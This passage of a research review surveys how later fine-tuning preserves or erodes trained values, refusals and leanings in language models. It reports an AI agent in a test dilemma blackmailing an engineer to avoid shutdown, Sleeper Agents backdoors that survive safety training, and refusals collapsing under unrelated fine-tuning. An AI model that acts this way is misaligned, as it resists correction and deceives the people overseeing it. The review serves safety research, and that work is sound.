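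The researchers then varied how much extra it cost to follow the charter. In the main test, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest one. The version trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew at a steady rate as that premium rose. The version that had seen the 2% followed the rule far less often as the premium rose. The charter still influenced its choices somewhat, but mainly when the premium was small.

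Reminders did little to bring the behaviour back. Telling Gemma 3 27B to follow the charter by name, without describing its rules, produced no significant improvement. Describing the rules in full did, but that prompt gave the model the information it might have forgotten.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

Fine-tuning cannot cover every situation in which a value matters, so developers hope that a model will apply what it has read to the remaining cases. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning data in which every answer followed the charter but only five of its seven rules decided the choice. The control and charter-trained models learned those five rules equally well. When one of the other two rules decided the case, midtraining raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

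Part of that gain came from worked examples in the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples for those two rules with general descriptions. In a separate test with Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked examples for every rule and then fine-tuned on ambiguous data. The model followed the charter in 37% of cases, compared with 65% after training on the usual documents and 22% in the control. The model may have scored lower because it never learned to apply rules it had only read about, rather than because it forgot them.

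A second experiment did show a loss during fine-tuning. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with a double semicolon. They then fine-tuned models on code that used four of the rules and never used another four. Models of every size came to use the first four more often and the other four less often. Rules of syntax are closer to format than to values, but the result suggests that a rule can fade when the training examples leave it out, because each example trains the model to write without it.

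### When RL replaces SFT

RL preserved old skills better than SFT in most comparisons, but the charter had less influence after RL than after SFT. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason, so they added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished assistant, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They then trained it on the ambiguous assignments with either SFT or GRPO, an RL method. After SFT, the charter-trained version led the control by 34 points in the paper's discussion, but by 20 in its full results table. After RL without written reasoning, it led by 8, and every version chose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases.

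This may be less of a contradiction than it seems. Both motives succeed equally often on ambiguous assignments, so by the formula of Cho and colleagues, RL should leave the balance between them unchanged. Before this training, the charter-trained assistant chose the charter's crew in 26% of cases and the cheapest in 32%, while the control did so in 17% and 28%. Counting only these two choices, the charter's share was 45% for the charter-trained assistant and 38% for the control. That 7-point gap is close to the 8 points after RL. RL may therefore have preserved a weak motive at its original strength, while SFT made it stronger. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same reasoning would leave the profit-trained version at only 27%, and the paper reports that all versions ended up roughly alike.

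With written reasoning on, the charter-trained model had a moderate lead before RL and a slightly smaller one after 256 steps. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Compassion after unrelated training

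Later training can also weaken a value even when nothing in that training conflicts with it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B assistant to show concern for animals. One copy learned from about 2,500 documents that presented animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. Another learned from a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions and scored their advice on 26 problems in areas like farming, research and wildlife management.

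| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents, % | Trained on questions and answers, % | Gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The documents' advantage over the answers was mostly gone after 2,500 examples, and after 5,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison is not quite fair, because the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, but that does not explain why the advantage disappeared.

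The scores are an imperfect measure of compassion. Both rose between 2,500 and 5,000 ordinary examples, although those examples had nothing to do with animals. In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction tuning alone raised a pretrained model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, so the scores partly reflect the ability to answer questions. Answers also earn credit for mentioning effects on animals unprompted, and a model that has learned to answer briefly will mention fewer things. Some of the fall from 76.8% may therefore reflect shorter answers rather than less compassion.

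The model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference was still significant after ordinary instruction tuning. In another experiment, SFT greatly reduced compassion towards animals, but RL with a general reward for helpfulness did not. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), values trained before any instruction tuning survived later SFT. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their own results differ because of the order of training.

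These problems all show whether a model gives weight to animals when it advises someone, which is closer to endorsing a value than to giving something up for it.

### How early SFT sets opinions

Political and moral opinions are easier to track during training, because researchers can ask many saved copies of a model the same questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this with four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the issue.

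SFT changed these stances early. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca instead left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but the models copied the most common stance in each. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

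A neutral answer can reflect a value or just a style of phrasing. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so a model trained on them could copy the cautious phrasing without changing its priorities. The shift happened quickly, which fits this explanation, because models also pick up new formats early in fine-tuning.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three preference methods: DPO, PPO (an RL method that penalises distance from the starting model) and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a frozen copy of the model). They report little or no further change on two standard preference datasets, but some of their figures show larger changes. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The changes on abortion and immigration were mostly smaller.

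One reason for the modest changes is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. For a clearer signal, the researchers wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, PPO still barely changed the stances Llama 3 3B had after SFT. DPO raised support by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they were opposed. SimPO raised support by 15 points. So a stance can survive preference training because the preferred and rejected answers differ little in stance, or because the method keeps the model near its starting point.

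### Removing a learned leaning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to remove political leanings that they had trained in. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. With paraphrases of some of these questions, they made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B by SFT, with the share of Democratic answers in the data rising from 0% to 100%. They measured each version's leaning as

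agreement = answers matching the Democratic majority / answers matching either majority

The eleven versions scored from 0.00 to 0.99, where 0.5 means no leaning. Each then received further training on mixtures of answers that again ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic.

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version back to the neutral value of 0.5, however extreme its starting point. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. It neutralised a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the other party. When the later training included GRPO, some versions never reached 0.5 under any mixture. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO preserved the original leaning most strongly.

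The difference between SFT and DPO follows from what each method aims for. Take a question with two possible answers, and let *q* be the share of training examples that favour the first. If training runs until it converges, the log-odds of the first answer become

after SFT: ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

after DPO: old log-odds + (1/*β*) × ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

where *β* sets how strongly DPO ties the model to a frozen copy of itself. With balanced data, *q* is 0.5 and the logarithm is zero. SFT therefore takes the model to even odds from any starting point, while DPO leaves the old log-odds unchanged. If a model gives the first answer 99% of the time, its log-odds are 4.6. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, 61% of the DPO examples must favour the other answer to bring it back to even odds. Real training stops before full convergence, so the figure is only a guide.

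GRPO has a different problem because it learns from differences in reward among several answers the model gives to the same question. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, eight sampled answers will all agree in 92% of cases, and GRPO learns nothing from those cases. Liu and colleagues suggest this lack of variety may be why GRPO changes leanings less, especially after DPO has made the model more confident.

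Durability is not always desirable, because resistance to later training preserves unwanted leanings as well as desirable values. In these results, SFT was the most dependable way to remove an unwanted leaning, though it also does the most damage to old skills.

A leaning that later training has reversed can still leave traces. Liu and colleagues took models that had ended up leaning Democratic after three stages of training and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. This flipped 28% of the Democratic answers in models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage, and 83% in models that had first leaned Republican. With only two stages, the difference was smaller, 26% against 37%. The models' survey answers had looked alike beforehand, but an earlier Republican leaning seems to have made it easier to turn them Republican again.

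In all of these tests, the model picks an option in a survey. The tests measure what it endorses when neither answer has consequences for it.

### What early persona directions show

Some features of a model's character form very early in pretraining and survive everything that follows. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits inside OLMo 3 7B: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. For each trait, they had the model write texts about a character who showed it and a character who showed the opposite, and computed

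persona vector = average internal state with the trait − average internal state with its opposite

Adding a trait's vector to the model's internal state while it writes should make the trait stronger. Such vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The traits could appear even earlier, since the method fails until a model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

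Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant after SFT, DPO and RL, although their directions kept changing. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable vectors and the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. Post-training also weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, mainly during DPO and only a little further during RL.

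This result is good evidence that later training does not erase a model's internal representation of a trait, but much weaker evidence that values last. A model needs some representation of evil to write a villain or recognise cruelty, and the finished assistant does not behave evilly unless someone adds the vector. The surviving representation is closer to knowledge of a character type than to one of the model's own priorities. If anything, the result suggests that post-training hides unwanted traits rather than removing them.

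### A constitution that lasted through RL

The best evidence that a trained value can persist in a model's actions comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants its Claude models to have. They then tested the models in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him and save itself. Training on the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them targeted this kind of situation.

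In this test, the agent has to give up its assigned goal and its own survival to act on the value. To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of those then had SFT on carefully written answers about harmlessness or the model's values. All four then went through RL. The benefits of the documents and the better SFT data lasted throughout RL, and behaviour kept improving in all four versions.

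Kutasov and colleagues used only RL tasks that reward harmless behaviour, because these seemed most likely to reduce misconduct. This was therefore a sensible test of whether ordinary safety training would make the documents unnecessary, and it found that such training would not. But because the later training supported the value, the experiment can't show how well the value would last under months of RL on programming or under examples that reward the opposite. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

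Their results also seem to conflict with those of Baines and colleagues on how knowing, endorsing and acting on values are related. The Claude models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, but in the charter experiment, two models with the same knowledge behaved in opposite ways. The results probably differ because the researchers varied different parts of the training. Kutasov and colleagues varied the documents and kept the later training similar, so better documents could improve knowledge, endorsement and behaviour together. Baines and colleagues used the same documents throughout and varied the fine-tuning examples, which changed only the behaviour those examples demonstrated. A model's knowledge of its principles may therefore predict its behaviour well when the models being compared had the same later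 training, and poorly when they didn't.

The Claude models' endorsement of the values differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what they themselves think. This gap remained after SFT on answers that followed the constitution, and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A survey that used only one wording could overstate or understate how far a model had adopted the values.

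### Support, silence and contradiction

Sorting the studies by what the later training rewarded resolves much of their disagreement about how long values last. Values lasted when the later training rewarded them, as in the RL on harmlessness. They also lasted when the new examples fitted more than one value and the earlier documents supported one of them over the others. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on in midtraining. When a few examples rewarded a competing motive, that motive overrode the charter, at least in assignments that resembled those examples.

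Results are least consistent when the later training is unrelated to the value, which may be the most common case in practice. Concern for animals faded under a few thousand ordinary SFT examples but not under RL for general helpfulness. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training on reasoning, and that midtraining brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Values originally trained by RL might hold up better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that beneficial traits trained this way extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. None of these experiments tracked whether a model knows a value, endorses it and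 acts on it when that requires a sacrifice, all through a long run of unrelated training, so nobody yet knows which of the three fades first.

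## Do the rates differ because of the content, or because of when and how much it was trained?

Models learn most of their refusals later than most of their facts, and from far less data, so timing or volume could explain why refusals often disappear first. To isolate the effect of content, researchers would have to teach a model facts and refusals at the same point in training, from equal numbers of similar-looking examples, and then train it on something else. None of the experiments below does exactly that, but several hold one factor fixed while varying another.

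### Equal training in both orders

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed most of the difference in timing and volume. They started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B and trained it on an ability task and then a safety task, then repeated this in the reverse order. Each stage lasted 100 steps, usually with 16 examples per step.

The ability tasks were science questions (ARC), common-sense questions with five options (CommonsenseQA) and common-sense statements to answer with yes or no (CommonsenseQA 2). The safety tasks were more varied. In ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement about a social group is toxic. In BBQ, it answers questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as whether rich or poor people in a neighbourhood use drugs, and "Can't answer" is often correct. In SaFeRDialogues, it learns to reply gracefully when someone objects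 to what it said.

The table shows how much accuracy each task lost when the model was trained on it first and on the other task second. The last two columns show that loss divided by how far accuracy was above chance before the second stage. SaFeRDialogues has free-text replies, so it has no chance level.

| Ability task | Safety task | Ability lost, points | Safety lost, points | Ability lost, % of margin above chance | Safety lost, % of margin above chance |
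| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.10 | 6.87 | 0 | 17 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.02 | 43.45 | 2 | 67 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.38 | 3.21 | 1 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.05 | 3.98 | 0 | 10 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.87 | 46.85 | 34 | 72 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | −0.03 | 0.84 | 0 | – |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | ToxiGenQA | 9.29 | 38.05 | 84 | 92 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | BBQ | 7.37 | 13.52 | 67 | 21 |
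| CommonsenseQA 2 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.00 | 4.36 | −9 | – |

The safety task lost more points than the ability task in all nine pairs, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8. This is the best evidence that safety training fades faster even when it has no disadvantage in timing or volume. But correcting for chance reverses the result in one pair. The model scored only 61% on CommonsenseQA 2, where guessing gives 50%, and later training on BBQ removed two thirds of that margin. When the tasks were trained in the opposite order, BBQ lost only a fifth of its margin over guessing.

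The largest losses probably have a more specific cause than safety. In half of the BBQ training questions, the text gives too little information to decide, so the model should answer that it can't tell. Science questions always have a real answer, so training on them teaches the model to pick one. If the BBQ test has the same balance, a model that gets every clear question right and always names a group in the unclear ones would score 50%. The model scored 54.6% after training on ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA. It still scored 84.5% after training on the yes/no task, which has no lettered options.

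None of these tasks involves refusing a harmful request, and the model started without any assistant training. In two of the three safety tasks, the model chooses a label or an option, so the experiment mainly compares judgements about bias and toxicity with judgements about science and common sense.

Some differences appeared within a single task, where timing, format and number of examples were equal. Ung and colleagues sampled the same number of ToxiGenQA examples for each social group. After training on each ability task, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims, and the ranking of the thirteen groups by accuracy lost was similar after ARC and CommonsenseQA (a rank correlation of 0.69). In the worst case, one group lost 10 points more than the average. Content seems to matter here, although the amount of pretraining text about each group may have differed.

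### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

One possible reason for such differences is that the same change in the weights damages some content more. Let *g* be the slope of the old task's loss at the current weights and *H* the matrix of its curvatures, which describe how quickly the slope changes. For a small change Δ in the weights,

rise in old loss ≈ *gᵀ*Δ + ½ Δ*ᵀH*Δ

A model that has just finished training on the old task is close to the lowest point of its loss, where the slope is almost zero, so only the curvature term remains. Along a single direction, this gives

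rise in old loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (weight change)²

If later training moves the weights by 0.1, the old loss rises by ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05 with a curvature of 10, and by 0.5 with a curvature of 100. A rise of 0.05 per token lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 5%, and a rise of 0.5 lowers it by about 39%. Moving the weights twice as far makes the rise four times as large, which helps explain why higher learning rates in the second stage caused more forgetting in these experiments.

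Ung and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction after training on each task alone. BBQ and ToxiGenQA had much sharper minima than the ability tasks, but SaFeRDialogues, the safety task that was forgotten least, did not. Curvature explained 85% of the variance in average forgetting, but with only six tasks, the two with the sharpest minima could produce most of that fit.

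The steepest curvature also gives only an upper limit on the harm, because later training may never move the weights in that direction. The formula is reliable only near the starting point, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also notes. A run that reduces refusals from nearly 100% of answers to a minority has probably gone beyond that range.

Curvature depends on the training as well as the content, so it does not settle the question in favour of content. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on data containing varying shares of ordinary pretraining text, then went back to training it on pretraining text alone. At every step of this later training, it split the change in the fine-tuned loss into the slope term and the curvature term. The less pretraining text the fine-tuning data had contained,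 the more the curvature term mattered, and the loss curved sharply in exactly the direction the later training moved. The fine-tuned behaviour could disappear even when the slopes of the two losses did not conflict.

The curvature of the loss on old content can also change with the training mix. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found that when the new training mix for OLMo 2 7B was mostly mathematics, the loss on general web text was about ten times sharper than the loss on other tasks. The same pretraining knowledge would therefore be more vulnerable to forgetting under some training mixes than others.

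Safety training also doesn't always leave a sharp minimum. In Guo and colleagues' models, it reduced the curvature for refusals, but refusals still collapsed under later training. The two groups measured different behaviors, BBQ answers and refusals, but curvature before later training evidently doesn't always predict forgetting.

Some evidence suggests that kinds of content differ in curvature within one model. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* reports that curvature can separate the weight directions that mainly support memorised text from those that support general computation. Memorised text and logical reasoning were at opposite ends of the range, with arithmetic and factual recall in between. Editing the model removed memorised text while preserving reasoning. But deliberately removing weight directions is different from letting ordinary training change them,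 so this result doesn't show which content a model would forget first.

### Does the larger dataset win?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that the rates differ because of how much the model was trained on each thing. It proposes that a model behaves like a spring. Alignment training stretches the model away from what it learned in pretraining, and a little further training lets it snap back. The paper calls this elasticity.

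Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 needs a code of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 needs only 1 bit, so a model with a lower training loss compresses better. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible texts that branches at every token, and assume that a model can learn the tree only down to a certain depth, which grows with model size. When a model learns several datasets together, the probability of each branch is

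combined probability = sum over datasets of (share of all the data × probability in that dataset)

They then consider a very large dataset, standing for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the third grows, the theorem compares how fast compression changes for the other two:

change for the alignment data ≈ constant × *k* × change for the pretraining data

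Here *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With the 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens and 45 billion post-training tokens reported for Olmo 3, *k* is about 130. In the spring analogy, a dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the same force stretches a weak spring much further than a stiff one. The formula doesn't depend on what the data contain, so it implies that a fact and a refusal with equal amounts of training would be equally durable.

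The theorem supports that conclusion only weakly. It describes a model that learns all three datasets together, whereas real models learn them in sequence, and the pretraining text is no longer present when fine-tuning begins. In the one-layer model of fact learning described earlier, old data that is not replayed drops out of the target completely, however much of it there was. The proof also assumes that the datasets are unrelated and that their probabilities all follow the same Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main limitation of their theory.

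The theorem's sign also conflicts with the paper's interpretation. The paper defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means better compression, yet it treats a rise in the rate as damage. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a little unrelated data slightly improves compression of the alignment set. The experiments are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the proof is.

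Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model after each third of a fine-tuning run and had each copy generate answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later copy's answers. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202, respectively. The researchers conclude that a model returns to earlier behavior more easily than it moves to later behavior. But the later copy had also trained longer on the same kind of data, which alone could lower its loss.

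Another experiment tested the return more directly by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Scores for positivity or safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. It was also steeper when the first training set was larger, which is harder to reconcile with the spring analogy, since a larger set should act like a stiffer spring. However, the models trained on larger sets started from higher scores and had further to fall.

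More pretraining might also make a model easier to disturb in general. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves, for a simple linear network, that what the network learned in pretraining becomes more sensitive to fine-tuning on a different task as pretraining gets longer. If the same is true of language models, this sensitivity could explain the faster fall after longer pretraining without any pull towards the pretraining data, and more pretraining doesn't simply protect the old content from later training.

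### Testing the pull towards pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the forward-and-back experiment with safe answers and with misaligned ones. In both cases the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the forward stage had lasted. A few steps of training on ordinary answers removed most of the misalignment. Recent fine-tuning is therefore fragile in either direction, not only when it teaches safety.

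Their theory adds the variety of the training data as a factor. Let *a* be the share of answers that are aligned. For answers of a single token, and ignoring similarities between tokens, *a* changes at a speed proportional to

*a*(1 − *a*) × [pull of the new data − *a* × *N*(aligned) + (1 − *a*) × *N*(other)]

*N* is the narrowness of a group of answers, measured as the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers within that group. Refusals have a narrowness of 1 in a model that always refuses in the same way, and 0.1 in a model that chooses evenly among ten ways. If 90% of each model's answers are aligned and the other 10% have a narrowness of 0.1, the two narrowness terms push the aligned share down with a strength of 0.89 in the first model and 0.08 in the second.

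To test this, Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores, and they lost safety faster than other models starting from the same score. This happened whether the later training data were harmful or were Alpaca instructions. The researchers could not measure the forces in models of this size, so the results agree only with the direction of the effect the theory predicts. For newly written facts, by contrast, varied examples of a fact had no clear effect on how long the model retained it.

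The models had not fully returned to their starting state, even when their behaviour suggested they had. The researchers stopped the reverse training once the safety score was back at the original model's level. These models still gave the earlier safe answers a higher probability than the original did, generally more so after a longer first stage, and they relearned the safe behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining alone doesn't explain this difference. Similarly, models whose misalignment had apparently been cured became misaligned again within a few steps.

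Bach and colleagues tested whether individual training examples pull an aligned model back toward its pretrained weights. They compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. Examples with large gradients weakened refusals most, and their gradients pointed toward the pretrained weights slightly more than those of examples with medium gradients. The correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41, and appeared only in the last layer. A return toward the pretrained state is probably part of why refusals weaken, but much of the effect could have other causes.

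### Does early training last longer?

Pretraining comes before fine-tuning and uses more data, so either the timing or the amount of data could explain why a model reverts towards its pretrained behaviour. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues for timing, hypothesising that the large changes early in training set a lasting direction that reversion follows.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, varied when models saw the content while keeping the amount fixed. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text and trained them on 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of text about music. Each model saw its music text exactly once, but the researchers varied how much of it came during pretraining rather than post-training, from none to all. They then fine-tuned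 the models on chemistry.

Models that saw more of the music text early were worse than the others at predicting such text right after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry training. The researchers conclude that dividing the text between the two stages works best. In another experiment, every model also trained on the music text during post-training until it stopped improving. The models then predicted the text about equally well, but those that had also seen it early forgot less. So a test taken right after training can fail to show differences in how much models will later forget.

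Early exposure also helped when the content was instruction data instead of music, and a similar pattern appeared at a billion parameters. But the researchers measured only the loss on held-out text, because models this small score close to chance on most tasks. Moving data into pretraining also mixes it with much more text of other kinds. The Pythia-70M experiment suggests that this mixing alone could make the content more durable, so timing may not account for all of the benefit.

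In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with values. They wrote a constitution for an assistant and had another model add first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, explaining how the text related to those values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, another was trained on the same comments only near the end, and others were trained on them at both times or never. All the models then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations.

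The test of values used dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that the results of a life-saving drug trial are fabricated, and must either report this or hide it to keep the drug available. Models with early exposure ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values. The model with late exposure ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the models that never saw the comments. The model with only early exposure also avoided risky choices 19 percentage points more often than the model with late exposure. This gap was about 4 points in smaller models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

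For resisting harmful requests, late exposure was enough and sometimes better. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals a model learns in SFT. This difference suggests that the best time to teach something depends on what is being taught, but the results only measure how well the models learned, not how long they retained it.

After SFT, the paper's models trained on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All of them got worse on the value tests, but those with early exposure still scored higher than the others. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier SFT restored both values and refusals.

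Values thus seem to have outlasted refusals under the same later training. But timing could also explain this, because the models with early exposure had trained on text about the values since the start of pretraining, while every model learned to refuse mainly in SFT. The scores are also hard to compare, because the value tests use the relative probabilities of a few given answers, while the refusal test counts complete replies. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer the value tests with a single letter, so the researchers had to begin the answer for them.

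The researchers got a similar result when they disturbed the models in a different way, by removing from their internal states the direction most closely tied to refusing. Resistance to harmful requests collapsed in every model, but the models with early exposure remained the most aligned on the value tests. This suggests that the values do not depend on the same mechanism as the refusals, though it is little evidence of how the values would hold up under months of ordinary training. Whether they would survive RL is also unknown.

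Some kinds of later training can override values even when a model learned them early. *Alignment Pretraining* tested four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on many extra texts about well-behaved AI. The researchers fine-tuned each model on three narrow datasets, one of which contained risky financial advice. All four models showed emergent misalignment, meaning that they misbehaved far beyond the subject of the examples, and no version of pretraining gave consistent protection. The fine-tuning data here encouraged bad conduct, while the later data in the chemistry experiment, where the values survived, was unrelated to them.

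### Does later training touch the content at all?

A behaviour can survive a large amount of later training if that training never penalises it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when a rare cue appeared in the prompt. The bad behaviour survived later safety training. Without the cue, such a model already gives the answers that safety training rewards. Its error is small, so the training changes little, and the response to the cue can remain intact.

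This persistence is hard to explain by timing or volume, since the behaviour came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It was also the kind of conduct that safety training aims to remove, not a neutral fact or a basic skill.

Feng and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain mathematically how content can be out of reach in this way. The strength of each feature is a product of two weights, *a* × *b*. Training changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*, so if both are zero, neither can grow. A network that isn't pretrained on the music text has no separate features for music. Post-training can then teach it about music only by changing features that it also uses for other text, and chemistry training changes them again.

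With early exposure, the network forms separate features for music, which post-training can strengthen. The chemistry data never activate these features, so their gradient is zero and they keep their strength. In this theory, early training makes content last only by reducing the overlap between the features it uses and those that later data activate.

The constitution experiment is a small example of content surviving a training stage that omitted it. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the finished model prompts where that article was relevant. The model with early exposure still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. A model that had never seen the constitution in pretraining didn't cite them at all. Still, most of the early-exposure model's citations disappeared,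 although nothing in the SFT data argued against those articles.

Later training can therefore change a behavior that its data doesn't address. The chemistry material did not argue for helping with harmful requests, yet it weakened refusals in every model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how this can happen. The first steps of fine-tuning on an unrelated task may barely move the weights in directions that affect safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss turns later steps toward those directions. If so, checking the gradients at the start of training would not reveal the risk.

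Overlap also depends on the situation in which a behaviour appears. Ordinary instruction examples all show the model complying, so they overlap with refusals far more than with any particular fact. In the charter experiment, conflicting answers in only 2% of the examples were enough because they dealt with the same decision as the test. A behaviour tied to a rare cue overlaps with almost nothing the model does later.

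To separate the effect of overlap from that of content, researchers could teach a model to refuse only when a rare cue appears and to state an invented fact only after another rare cue, then fine-tune it on ordinary instructions. If overlap explains the different rates, the refusal and the fact should last about equally long. If the refusal still disappears much sooner, despite equal margins and the same number of examples, something about refusing itself would have to explain the difference.
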